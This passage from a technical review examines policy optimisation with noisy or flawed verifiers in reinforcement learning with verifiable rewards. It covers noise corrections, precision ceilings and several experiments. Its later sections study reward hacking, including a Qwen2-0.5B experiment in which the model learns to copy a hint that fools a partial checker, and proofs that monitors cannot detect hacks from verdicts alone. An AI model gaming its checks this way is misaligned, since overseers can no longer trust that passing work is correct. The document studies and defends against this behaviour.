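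The simplest case uses the raw reward, without GRPO's division by σ. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's expected reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Correct and wrong responses differ in expected reward by J, so the odds of a correct response grow by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{J/\beta}$$

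For example, a reference policy that is right 30% of the time has odds of 0.43. With a penalty weight of 0.5, a clean reward multiplies these odds by $e^2 = 7.39$ to give 3.17, an accuracy of 76%. A noisy reward with J = 0.4 multiplies them by $e^{0.8} = 2.23$ to give 0.95, an accuracy of 49%. More training cannot close this 27-point gap, because the optimal policy for the objective that the developer chose is 49% accurate.

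GRPO's normalisation raises both figures because dividing by σ, which is never more than 0.5, at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. With the same start and the same β, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives nearly 100% for a clean reward and about 68% when both error rates are 30%, so the ceiling is higher but remains.

A weight of 0.5 is far larger than the values developers use. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, for which the simple formula gives 99.99% accuracy when J = 0.4 and 84% when J = 0.1. At the 0.001 that Guo and colleagues used, noise barely lowers the optimal accuracy unless J is almost zero. Noise lowers the optimum more on questions that the reference policy rarely solves. If the policy is right once in 10,000 attempts, then β = 0.04 and J = 0.4 give an optimum of 69%, compared with almost 100% for a clean reward.

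The ceiling also depends on holding the penalty weight β fixed. Only the ratio J/β appears in the formula, so lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 at J = 0.4 restores the optimum of 76%. Random errors change how much a given penalty reduces accuracy, but not the best accuracy available at each distance from the reference policy. The theorem of El Mansouri and colleagues is therefore correct for a fixed penalty but gives little support to the idea that random errors impose a permanent ceiling. Lowering β does reduce the stability that the penalty provides, which may matter more when gradients are noisier.

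### The backward and forward corrections

A developer who knows the error rates can try to correct for the noise when updating the policy. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. One, backward correction, uses the corrected reward $\hat{R}$ described earlier, which requires both error rates. Overestimating them makes the divisor in $\hat{R}$ too small, which makes the corrected rewards too variable.

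The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. It replaces the advantage with a coefficient of $\rho_1$ for every accepted response and $\rho_1 - 1$ for every rejected one. With a false negative rate of 20%, these coefficients are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average coefficient is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false positive rate of 10%, a wrong response's average coefficient is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J, where J is one minus the sum of the two error rates. The policy learns by making wrong responses less likely, which makes correct responses more likely because the probabilities add up to one. The average update is J times the clean gradient, and the correction never divides by a small number.

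Cai and colleagues pass the coefficients from both corrections directly to the update because GRPO's normalisation would cancel the corrections. For the backward correction, they subtract the average reward of the other responses in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing by default.

The false negative rate still has to be estimated. Wang and colleagues estimated their error rates by observing the reward for the same action repeatedly, but this doesn't work for a deterministic answer-matcher, which gives the same result every time. Cai and colleagues instead send a random 10% of rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model that judges answers. If TinyV overturns 5 of those rejections, the estimate is 50 false negatives in total. With 150 accepted responses, the estimated false negative rate would be 50/(50 + 150)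 = 25%. The calculation assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV correctly judges the responses it receives.

In the main synthetic test, they flipped clean verdicts at random, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and nearly matched training on clean rewards. Uncorrected training also damaged abilities outside mathematics. A three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.7% to 50.0% without correction, but was 61.3% with the forward correction.

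In another test, the errors depended on the format of the answer. The false positive rate was 20% throughout, but the false negative rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% with uncorrected rewards. It rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

The straight-line theory does not predict such damage. J was 0.70 in the main test, the same as in the experiments where Plesner and colleagues found little loss. In the format test it was 0.75 or 0.35 depending on the format, so a correct response was always more likely to pass than a wrong one. Something specific to these runs, such as unstable updates, must have added to the harm from noise.

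To study real verifier errors, Cai and colleagues compared several ways of improving on a rule-based checker. The table shows average accuracy across the six problem sets, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
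| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points to the plain checker's score. Appeals without the correction lowered the score in three of the four models. A likely reason is that the judge accepts some wrong answers on appeal along with the correct ones. In a check on 500 responses, the language-model verifier wrongly accepted 168, while the rule-based checker wrongly accepted none. The benefit is less consistent when a model gets eight attempts per problem, as the chance that at least one is correct rose in two models and fell slightly in the other two.

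It isn't clear that knowing the error rate produced these gains. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, so the uncorrected reward already gives the right direction. Their runs used a KL weight of only 0.001, too small for a lower ceiling to explain the difference. But when the verifier rejects all eight responses in a group, the forward correction also pushes down the probability of each one, whereas GRPO would ignore the group.

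When the experimenters gave the forward correction false negative rates between 10% and 30%, with a true rate of 20%, performance hardly changed. This could mean that the correction tolerates a poor estimate, as they concluded, but it is equally consistent with the estimate being unimportant and the change of algorithm producing most of the improvement. Running the same algorithm with an arbitrary constant, far from any plausible error rate, would distinguish between the two explanations.

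### Correcting GRPO and Dr. GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues also use both error rates, which can differ between questions, to construct an unbiased reward. This is enough for Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by σ. Ordinary GRPO also needs an adjustment to the variance, because correcting only the average reward would leave σ distorted. For example, with both error rates at 25% and an accuracy of 99%, the noisy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for clean rewards.

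In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean removes the constant part of the correction, so the correction only multiplies the reward by 1/J. At J = 0.4, the reward becomes 2.5 times as large. If the error rates are the same for every question, a developer could get the same average update without the correction by multiplying the KL weight by 0.4 and the learning rate by 2.5. When the rates differ, the correction also restores equal weight to each question, as in the algebra and geometry example above, but it then needs a separate estimate for each question or type of question.

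El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped clean verdicts on mathematics and code tasks at known rates, and the correction recovered the lost performance. They then estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and compared training with and without the correction. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and up to 1.5 points in code.

In some synthetic tests, for example with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected run beat the run with clean rewards. Removing noise cannot explain this, because an unbiased correction can at best match the clean gradient on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as regularisation. Wang and colleagues, who saw the same result in some of their experiments, suspected that the noise increased exploration. Either effect could also contribute to the gains over uncorrected training.

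All these corrections require J to be positive and the errors to be random given whether the response is correct. A wrong answer key can break the first requirement, and a judge that prefers a certain style breaks the second. Cai and colleagues show that in the second case, the forward correction leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the coefficient a response receives and the direction in which it pushes the policy, taken among responses that are all correct or all wrong. This covariance is large when a phrase reliably fools the judge, and estimating the average error rates more accurately does not reduce it.

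## Theory of policy optimisation when errors depend on the response

The results on random errors do not apply to a verifier that repeats its mistakes, such as a test suite that accepts the same faulty sorting function every time. These persistent errors need a different theory. Plesner and colleagues caution that real verifiers have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases", and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines persistent errors in a deployed test suite.

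### The precision ceiling

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of a policy's correct responses and 10% of its wrong ones, so J = 0.8. If the errors are random, a correct response has an expected reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the policy with the highest expected reward always answers correctly. If instead the verifier always accepts the same wrong responses and always rejects the same correct ones, any policy that produces only accepted responses earns the full reward, even if they are all wrong.

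The final accuracy now depends on the policy's initial accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives formulas for the shares of a policy's output that are accepted correct responses and accepted wrong ones. If the policy starts at 30% accuracy and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, these shares are 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% and 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. If training scales up all accepted responses by the same factor, the final accuracy is 27/34 = 79%, which is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct). For a policy that starts at 5% accuracy, the shares are 4.5% and 9.5%, and the final accuracy is 32%, although the initial J is 0.8 in both cases.

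The KL-penalised optimum described earlier has this property because every accepted response now has the same expected reward. As β falls, the optimum's accuracy therefore approaches the precision, rather than 100% as it does under random errors.

The ceiling applies to each question separately, which makes the overall ceiling lower than the one calculated from pooled figures. If the policy is right 55% of the time on half of the questions and 5% on the other half, its average accuracy is still 30%. Precision is 92% on the first half and 32% on the second, so the policy ends at an average accuracy of 62% instead of 79%.

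Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same ceiling without training. They had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and then checked the passing programs with a much larger test suite. Resampling cannot raise accuracy above the precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, however many attempts are made. Weaker models had lower precision under the same tests, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues penalised each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because false positives are most common on the problems that need many attempts.

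Unlike resampling, training can change the proportions among accepted responses. Moya and colleagues give an example with one question and three responses: a correct one, an accepted error and a rejected one, each with its own adjustable logit. Gradient steps favour whichever accepted response is already more common. GRPO's normalisation changes the speed of this process on a single question but not its path. The last row of the table shows that path from the two starting points above.

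| Final accuracy | Start at 30% | Start at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, best policy | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed errors, starting proportions kept | 79% | 32% |
| Fixed errors, three-response example at 99% acceptance | 96.5% | 4% |

The precision is therefore a strict ceiling for resampling, but training can end well above or below it. The outcome also depends on how concentrated the responses are. If the 27% is 27 different correct responses at 1% each, while the 7% is a single stock reply, the stock reply gains share even though correct responses are almost four times as common.

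### When a recurring error still behaves like noise

A recurring false positive matters only if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it. According to Egashira and colleagues, its effect then depends largely on how often the trigger appears at the start of training and how well the underlying behaviour agrees with the oracle reward. For example, if a judge is too lenient towards responses that include an arithmetic check, a policy that learns to check its arithmetic will also get more answers right. In their experiments, the loss of accuracy tracks the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, a measure of how strongly training reinforces responses that contain the trigger.

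A recurring error can also act like noise because one network answers all the questions. Suppose the verifier reverses its verdicts on 40% of the questions, always the same ones. A policy that can tell these questions apart earns the full reward by answering them wrongly, which leaves it with 60% accuracy. A policy that cannot tell them apart has the same accuracy $p$ on both kinds, and its average reward is

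$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

This is the formula for random errors with J = 0.2, so the reward still rises with accuracy. Consistent with this account, Gupta and Joshi report that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. The protection lasts only until the policy memorises which questions are flipped, and repeated passes over the same questions give it more chances to do so. It is also absent when the flipped questions share a visible feature, such as a topic or an answer format.

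### Corrupted rewards and a second source of evidence

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed recurring reward errors well before RLVR. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a fixed true reward and a fixed observed reward that may differ from it. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In RLVR, a state corresponds to a question together with a response, and the observed reward corresponds to the verifier's verdict.

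Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which each state's true reward is one minus its original value and corruption keeps the observed reward the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The robot, for example, cannot know whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

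Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the theorem allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. Their second, more informative result assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that most states have a fairly high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a reward-maximising agent can lose 99% of the attainable reward when only two of 100 states are corrupt, because it seeks the state with the highest observed reward, which may be a corrupt one. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can lose just as much.

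Extra information can remove the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the only evidence about a state's reward comes from that state, so the agent can't detect that a high observed reward is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. For RLVR, this suggests checking a response with hidden tests, a human or several separately built verifiers. If at most one verifier is wrong about any response, three are enough. Verifiers that share a fault violate this condition, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges provide only as much information as about two independent ones.

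A second remedy, quantilisation, requires no new data. The agent chooses at random among all states with a high observed reward instead of going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06 under the same favourable assumptions. With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the equivalent method is to sample from the starting policy and keep a random accepted response. The probability that this response is correct equals the verifier's precision on those samples, so the method works well when correct responses greatly outnumber accepted errors. On the hard question above, where the starting policy is correct 5% of the time, the kept response is correct 32% of the time.

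### Almost every verifier is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy, meaning a substitute for the true reward, as hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order among policies that clean a fixed set of rooms.

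The reversal returns when policies can make random choices. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin over the attic has a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 on both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, on the set of all randomised policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not remove this requirement.

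Random errors meet this strict condition, because the expected reward $\rho_0 + Jp$ ranks policies by accuracy. A single recurring false positive violates it. Suppose a verifier's only error is to accept one wrong response. A policy that is correct half of the time and otherwise gives rejected answers earns an expected reward of 0.5, while a policy that is never correct but gives the wrongly accepted response 60% of the time earns 0.6. Nearly every verifier in use is therefore hackable, so hackability does not separate good verifiers from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

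For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for only two policies, the reference policy and the one that is optimal under its repaired reward. This guarantee rules out a loss of true reward at the end of optimisation, but not during it. To predict what happens in RLVR, we need to know which policies training passes through.

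### When accepted errors gain share

Moya and colleagues follow that path for a verifier that never changes and never rejects a correct response. They assume gradient flow, meaning exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which they call hacks. Accuracy is then $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

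$$(1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. Acceptance never falls under gradient flow, so the first term is never negative. Accuracy falls whenever the second term is larger. For example, with $p$ = 50% and $q$ = 30%, a one-point rise in acceptance adds 0.7 points of accuracy. If $q$ rises by two points at the same time, accuracy loses one point, for a net loss of 0.3 while the reward goes up.

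Whether $q$ rises depends on how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of response. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The log-odds of a hack among accepted responses, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, change at the rate

$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

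Hack bias is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so if the directions stay the same, a larger share pushes the policy harder towards hacks. Leakage measures a side effect of learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones. It is positive if that learning also favours hacks over correct responses, and negative if it works against hacks.

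Moya and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial task in which four numbers describe each response and the gradient can be computed exactly. One of the numbers, which can stand for reliance on a shortcut, averages +1 for hacks, −1 for correct responses and μ for rejected ones. At the start, leakage is −2(1 + μ) and hack bias is 4q. With μ = −0.5, leakage is −1, so hacks gain share at first only if they make up more than 25% of accepted responses. In runs that started with 66.7% acceptance, accuracy rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

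The rejected responses mattered as much as the accepted errors. In another set of runs, the initial hacked share was always 30%, and only μ varied. With μ = 0.5, rejected responses relied on the shortcut more than correct ones did, so training the policy away from them also moved it away from hacks, and accuracy rose throughout. With μ = −1.5, accuracy rose briefly and then began to fall. The verifier accepted the same wrong responses in both cases. Even a complete list of a verifier's false positives, with their frequencies, is therefore not enough to predict the result of training.

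The formula describes one moment in training. The three directions change as the policy learns, so hacks that are gaining share now may lose it later. The formula would also be hard to evaluate in a real run, because a developer who could sort accepted responses into correct ones and hacks would already have a better verifier.

### What the verdicts cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on detecting hacks from the records of a training run. They assume the developer has every question, response, verdict, probability and gradient, but no information about correctness except the verdicts.

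1. Detection: no monitor can reliably tell whether there are any hacks. The record would be the same if every accepted response were correct, so any alarm is as likely in that case as when hacks exist.
2. Identification: even a monitor that knows hacks exist cannot guarantee the right label for any accepted response. For each one, there is a possible truth under which the monitor is wrong at least half of the time.
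3. Selective control: no adjustment to training that uses only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct responses.

The second and third proofs use a swap much like the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. They start with one labelling of the accepted responses as correct or wrong, then exchange the two labels. The verifier accepts the same responses under both labellings, so training produces the same record and the same policy. An adjustment that reduces hacks under the first labelling therefore reduces correct responses under the second.

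A KL penalty is an adjustment of this kind, and it restrains good and bad changes alike. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of hacks can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-p_0)/(2\beta)}$ for a policy that starts at the reference with acceptance rate $p_0$. With the 34% acceptance rate from the first example, this bound is below 100% only if β is greater than 0.33. At the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no protection, although the actual change may be smaller.

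### Correcting the update with audits

Audits use a person or a more reliable check to determine whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes hacks more likely, and subtract it from the update. Because hacks and correct responses often share features, this correction can suppress both, so they first remove the part of it that would change the acceptance rate. Acceptance then rises as fast as it would without the correction, and any reduction in hacks comes with an equal increase in correct responses.

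Their theorem guarantees fewer hacks and more correct responses at the current policy if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards hacks. It assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces, but partial coverage can also work if the estimated direction is close enough to the true one. For example, if an auditor checks each accepted response with probability 25%, counting each discovered hack four times gives the right direction on average, but with more variance. The guarantee also requires that the verifier has no false negatives. If it rejects some correct responses, accuracy could fall because the policy stops producing them.

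They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last of the six pairs, and every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Each run then had 20 rounds of two questions, with eight responses per question. The table gives averages over five runs per method.

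| Method | Accepted | Correct | Hacks | 
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Raw correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

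The initial precision was 30.5/69.5 = 44%, so a policy that kept its starting proportions would have ended at 44% accuracy. GRPO ended at 2%, which confirms that accuracy can fall far below the initial precision. With a different mixture of training examples, accuracy fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The audits clearly produced the improvement, but the projection added little to the final result. Its benefit was faster learning, as accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. The published comparison also leaves out a simpler use of the same audits, setting the reward of every discovered hack to zero and otherwise running GRPO as usual. The set-up made hacking unusually easy, because the model had practised copying the hint and hacks outnumbered correct responses from the start. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in a real language model, but it doesn't show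 how often such conditions arise in ordinary training.

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took 72 audits per run, but the precursor of R1 trained on about 5.3 million responses. If the verifier accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would take more than 660,000 audits. People could not realistically do that many, so the auditor would have to be a slower or more expensive automatic verifier, with errors of its own.

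### How far worst-case impossibility reaches

The impossibility results concern guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling of responses as correct or incorrect. One such labelling counts a single colon as a correct solution and a careful derivation as a mistake, which anyone who reads the responses can rule out. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude the labellings on which their proofs depend.

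Under two opposite labellings, a monitor's chances of error on a given response add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more. But if prior knowledge makes one labelling 99 times as likely as the other, a monitor that relies on it is wrong only 1% of the time on average. Similarly, warning signs such as a sudden drop in response length prove nothing by themselves, but they are good evidence for a developer who knows that real solutions to these problems are long.

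Detecting hacks also takes far fewer audits than correcting for them. If 5% of accepted responses are hacks, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The same sample would probably miss a hack that makes up only 0.1% of accepted responses, but a rare hack does little damage until training makes it common, and by then a repeated audit would find it. The developer could then repair the verifier and return to an earlier version of the policy. Occasionally using a reliable check during training relies on the same idea.

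This defence fails when the auditor has the same blind spot as the verifier. A person can see at once that a colon is not a proof, but may miss a program's fault on an unusual input for the same reason the test author did. In this situation, prior knowledge is weakest and the impossibility results come closest to describing practice. More samples, longer training or a different penalty would not reveal these errors, because none of them adds information about which accepted responses are correct.

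## Experiments that add random errors to a reliable verifier

The theory of random errors is easiest to test with a verifier that is almost always right. Experimenters choose a task that has one, such as writing short programs that tests can check, and reverse a known share of the verifier's verdicts during training. They then score the trained policy with the original verifier as a substitute for the oracle. If two runs differ only in the share of reversed verdicts, any consistent difference between their scores is due to the added errors.

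In these experiments, verdicts are reversed at random, so a policy can't learn to trigger the errors. The experiments can therefore test the threshold, ceiling and cost readings of a fundamental barrier, but not over-optimisation. The original verifier may also have gaps. Plesner and colleagues ran three tests on each program, so their evaluation would have given full marks to a program that passed those three but failed on other inputs.

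### Error rates up to and beyond pure chance

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four responses to each. When they flipped the reward for a question, they flipped it for all four responses. With clean rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With flips on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), it peaked at 72.02%. Lower flip rates gave results close to the clean run. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, training collapsed. On two harder tests, the scores fluctuated so much that the run with 20% flips peaked above the clean one.

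Gupta and Joshi cite this result in their survey. The description of the method does not specify whether a question's reward stayed reversed when the question came up again, but this hardly matters for these runs. A batch held at most 128 questions, so the 150 steps in the published curves used at most 19,200 of the 57,000. The policy therefore probably never saw a question twice and had no chance to memorise which questions had reversed rewards, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a policy does memorise them.

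Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards for other responses to the same question. Flipping the rewards for all responses to a question is therefore more harmful under PPO. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on a question and the flip rate is 40%. The expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. If four correct responses are flipped to a reward of 0, PPO gives each an advantage of about −0.58 and makes them less likely. Under GRPO, the four equal rewards would give every response an advantage of zero, so the group would have no effect on the policy.

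Another experiment in the same paper makes the four-point loss at J = 0.2 weaker evidence of robustness. Lv and colleagues rewarded stock reasoning phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before falling as the responses grew too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% to over 70% therefore needed no verifier, and this model's MATH-500 score is a poor measure of how much the policy learned from the verdicts. Robustness also varied by model. Qwen-2.5-3B tolerated noise about as well as the larger Qwen model, but Llama-3.1-8B tolerated it poorly and did worse even with clean rewards.

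Rad and colleagues also tested negative values of J. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems for two epochs, or passes through the training set, and added false positives and false negatives at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their equation describes only the training questions, so finding the same boundary on held-out problems is a success for the theory. Two epochs are too few to test the rest of the prediction, that all runs with a positive J eventually reach the same accuracy.

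### Noise rates from 5% to 50% on short programs

Plesner and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep. They trained on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and validated on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that the program passed. They used GRPO with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty, which ruled out the ceiling that such a penalty creates under noise. In the main sweep, each random flip reversed every test result for all 16 responses, and they drew new flips whenever a problem came up again.

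The table gives results from the revised version of the paper for 37 runs with Qwen3 8B. Each score is the average of two evaluations late in training, at steps 239 and 259.

| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Validation score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
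| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The model scored 0.487 before training, so clean training added about 40 points. At 15% noise, the largest loss within the interval is 2.7 points, which would still leave 93% of that gain. For this kind of error, the threshold reading is wrong by a wide margin. Moderate noise may still lower the score, since the intervals allow losses of about three points at 20% noise. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs, not the choice of the 90 validation problems.

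The sweep also cannot show whether noise only slows learning or makes it plateau at a lower level, because some runs were still improving after step 259. At 40% noise, the best checkpoints solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% for clean training, but solved as many as the clean runs when both had 16 attempts. This favours slower learning, since the policy could still find correct programs but produced them less reliably.

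At 50% noise (J = 0), the test results carry no information, and the theory predicts only random drift. Final scores averaged 0.355, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Yet the best score in these runs averaged 0.599, well above the starting point. Picking the best checkpoint inflates this figure, but the gain probably also came from a penalty of −0.25 for responses with no code block, which the noise never altered. Early responses often rambled until they hit the length limit, so the penalty could teach the policy to finish with a program. It may account for part of the gain at every noise rate, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better presentation from better problem-solving.

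They also ran a small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 questions with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, and tested it on 198 harder ones. The peak score was 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% noise and 0.603 with 30% noise. This is weak evidence because each setting had only one run. Training with clean rewards raised the score by only six points, from 0.540, so noise that removed a fifth of that gain would have lowered the score by 1.2 points, too little to detect in a single run.

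### The same error rate in four arrangements

Flipping a whole group has a simple effect on GRPO, which Plesner and colleagues prove in the revised version. The flip changes every reward $r_i$ to $1-r_i$. Each reward's distance from the group mean keeps its size and changes sign, while the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage changes sign:

$$A_i' = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r)}{\text{std}(r)} = -A_i$$

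In the journey example, a flip would give the two correct responses advantages of −1.73 each and the six wrong ones +0.58, so the step would be the exact reverse of the right one. A flip reverses the ranking inside a group but doesn't scramble it. At a flip rate $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A_i$. At 15% noise, 85 of every 100 steps go in the right direction and 15 in the wrong one, for a net of 70 in the right direction.

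A noisy run is only roughly a slowed-down clean run, because the proof covers the average update from a given policy before clipping. Once a token's probability has moved outside the clipping range, correct and reversed updates no longer cancel in this way, and the remainder pulls the probability back towards the range. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, also rescales each update according to the sizes of recent gradients.

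Plesner and colleagues compared whole-group flips with three other ways of adding errors, all at a 10% error rate. In the first, a single random draw could flip one test's result for all 16 responses; in the second, every test result for one response; and in the third, one test result for one response.

| What one draw reverses | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, last | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
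| Nothing (clean) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test across the group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All results of one response | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test of one response | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Errors that hit responses separately lowered the best scores by three to five points, while errors shared across the group lowered them by about one point or less. Most of these arrangements had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. But separate errors did more harm than shared ones in both models, and the arithmetic of GRPO can explain why.

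Late in training, when the policy solves most problems, groups in which all 16 programs pass every test are common. A whole-group flip gives each program 0, and reversing one test for all of them gives each two thirds. Either way the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the flip does no harm. When each response has its own 10% chance of a flip, 81% of such groups contain at least one reversed response. If exactly one response is reversed, it gets an advantage of −3.87 even though it is correct. When each test result has its own chance of a flip, 99% of these groups contain an error.

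In mixed groups, independent flips also weaken the signal more than whole-group flips do. At 90% accuracy, the expected gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is 3.33 with clean pass-or-fail rewards. Whole-group flips at a 10% rate reduce the gap to 2.67. Independent flips at the same rate reduce it to 2.08 because they also raise the standard deviation of the rewards.

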